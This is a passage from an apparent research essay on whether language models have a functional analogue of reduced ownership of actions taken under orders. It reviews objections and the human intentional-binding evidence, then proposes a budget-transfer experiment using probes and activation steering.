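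Keshet's main objection is that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. In his view, making commitments requires both intrinsic intentionality (thoughts that are about something for the agent itself) and the capacity to take actions as one's own. A thermometer that displays 22°C has neither, since the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect, so their outputs are not theirs to own.

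Functionalists such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor held that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. A state that met all six criteria would have much of the causal role of reduced ownership, though perhaps not all of it. Keshet replies that equivalent behaviour doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system. That is a sound objection to inferring responsibility or feeling from behaviour, but not to the narrower claim that a model contains a functional analogue of reduced ownership, because that claim requires neither meaning for the system nor moral responsibility.

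Parts of Keshet's argument can also be tested. He writes that developers don't use sampling during training, but reinforcement learning trains models on their own sampled attempts. He also says that producing an output involves no self-reference, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that models process their own text differently and can check an answer against a stored plan. Neither fact shows commitment, but Keshet's own example suggests a test for it. A model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. Under the consequences criterion, by contrast, registering an action as its own would commit the model to dealing with the results.

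The last objection is that intentional binding may not measure the sense of agency even in people, which would make it unclear what a machine state would be analogous to. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, had people press a key and then watch a symbol change colour. In one condition the key press caused the change, while in the other the symbols had been changing colour all along, so the last change seemed inevitable. People felt responsible only in the first condition, but binding did not differ between the two. An earlier experiment without a key press in the baseline had produced the usual binding effect, which suggests that the effect came from the procedure. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* also found no significant correlation between binding and people's answers to a questionnaire about their sense of agency.

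The effect of orders has held up better than this might suggest. Akyüz and colleagues found average estimates of 348 milliseconds after free choices and 370 after forced ones, whichever condition came first. Caspar and colleagues had already argued that the extra event of hearing an instruction can't explain the effect. But the 22-millisecond difference is only about a third of the difference in the original experiment. Kong and colleagues also note that a measure doesn't necessarily capture an implicit form of agency just because participants aren't asked about agency.

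If binding turns out to be irrelevant, the evidence that people register actions less strongly when ordered to perform them would consist mostly of their explicit ratings. Reduced ownership in people might then be largely a judgement, and people themselves might fail the responsibility criterion. A machine could still meet all six criteria, but its state would be one that researchers had defined rather than found in people. Even with a sound human measure, the machine's state would match the human one in function, and *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* cautions against inferring a shared mechanism from that alone.

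### One experiment

A single experiment could separate most of these possibilities. A model manages two colleagues' small office budgets and has to take €5 from one of them. It writes the transfer itself, and the prompt truthfully states that no money moves otherwise. A tool turn then reports that the order of paper placed by the colleague whose budget was reduced has failed for lack of funds. The transfer may have caused the failure, but so may a client's late payment.

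The user's message differs between three conditions:

- Free choice: "Take €5 from either budget."
- Neutral instruction: "Take €5 from the budget that pays for the leaflets."
- Coercive command: "Take €5 from the budget that pays for the leaflets. That is an order, and I will replace you if you refuse."

As in the two-folder test, every transcript also contains an email ordering a colleague to use one of the budgets, and the orders to the model, which vary in phrasing, describe the budget instead of naming it.

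To hold the action fixed, the researchers pair each free trial with two matched trials in which the user requests the budget that the model chose. The model writes the transfer afresh each time, and the researchers keep only sets of three with identical transfers and identical tool reports. They measure beforehand how strongly the model favours each budget. In a further group of trials, the user orders the budget that the model didn't favour, which shows whether any effect depends on conflict between the order and the model's preference. The researchers turn off private reasoning in the main run, because a written thought such as "the user told me to" would be another difference between the trials.

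For the internal measure, the researchers train a probe to distinguish losses that the model's own action caused from losses that another program caused. They train it on a separate task that contains no orders, so it can't have learned the wording of one. They also record the model's uncertainty as it writes the transfer.

For the behavioural measures, the model can investigate the failed order and return the money, which is the right response whoever chose the budget. It also rates the transfer twice, once when the transfer appears in its own turn and once when it appears in a user turn. It then separately rates whether it wrote the transfer, how far the transfer caused the failure, how responsible it is, how responsible the user is, and how sure it is of these answers.

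| Hypothesis | Internal | Behavioural | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced ownership | Probe reads "self" more weakly after an order, in new wordings and tasks too | Less repair and less leniency after an order | Lower ratings of its own causal part and responsibility |
| Correct record of who decided | Source of the choice is readable, but the "self" reading doesn't change | Same repair and leniency | Higher rating for the user's responsibility, same rating for its own causal part |
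| Lower confidence | Higher uncertainty | More checking, including of unrelated facts | Ratings move towards the middle |
| Learned phrases | Any difference disappears when the wording changes | No change | Disclaimers, even when the order was to the colleague |
| No effect of orders | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The neutral instruction tests whether being told what to do is enough to weaken the state or whether pressure is necessary. If the state weakens only under the coercive command, the threat of replacement may be the cause. To check, the researchers would have to repeat the trials with a threat attached to the free choice.

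The decisive step is to steer the model's activations in the ordered trials. Without changing any text, the researchers push the activations along the probe's "self" direction until the probe's reading matches that of the paired free trial. If reduced ownership is real, repair, leniency and the ratings should all move back towards their levels in the free trials. The model should still correctly say that the user gave the order. If it starts to deny this, the direction also carries information about who decided, and the result no longer separates ownership from a record of who decided. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions should have no such effect.

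The number of different scenes matters more than the number of runs, since repeating one scene a thousand times mainly measures that scene. If the differences between twins have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting an average difference of 5 points with 80% probability takes about 126 scenes. The researchers should also check that steering changes attributions in the task without orders. If it doesn't, the direction has no causal influence even where the probe works, and a null result in the ordered trials would not be evidence about ownership.
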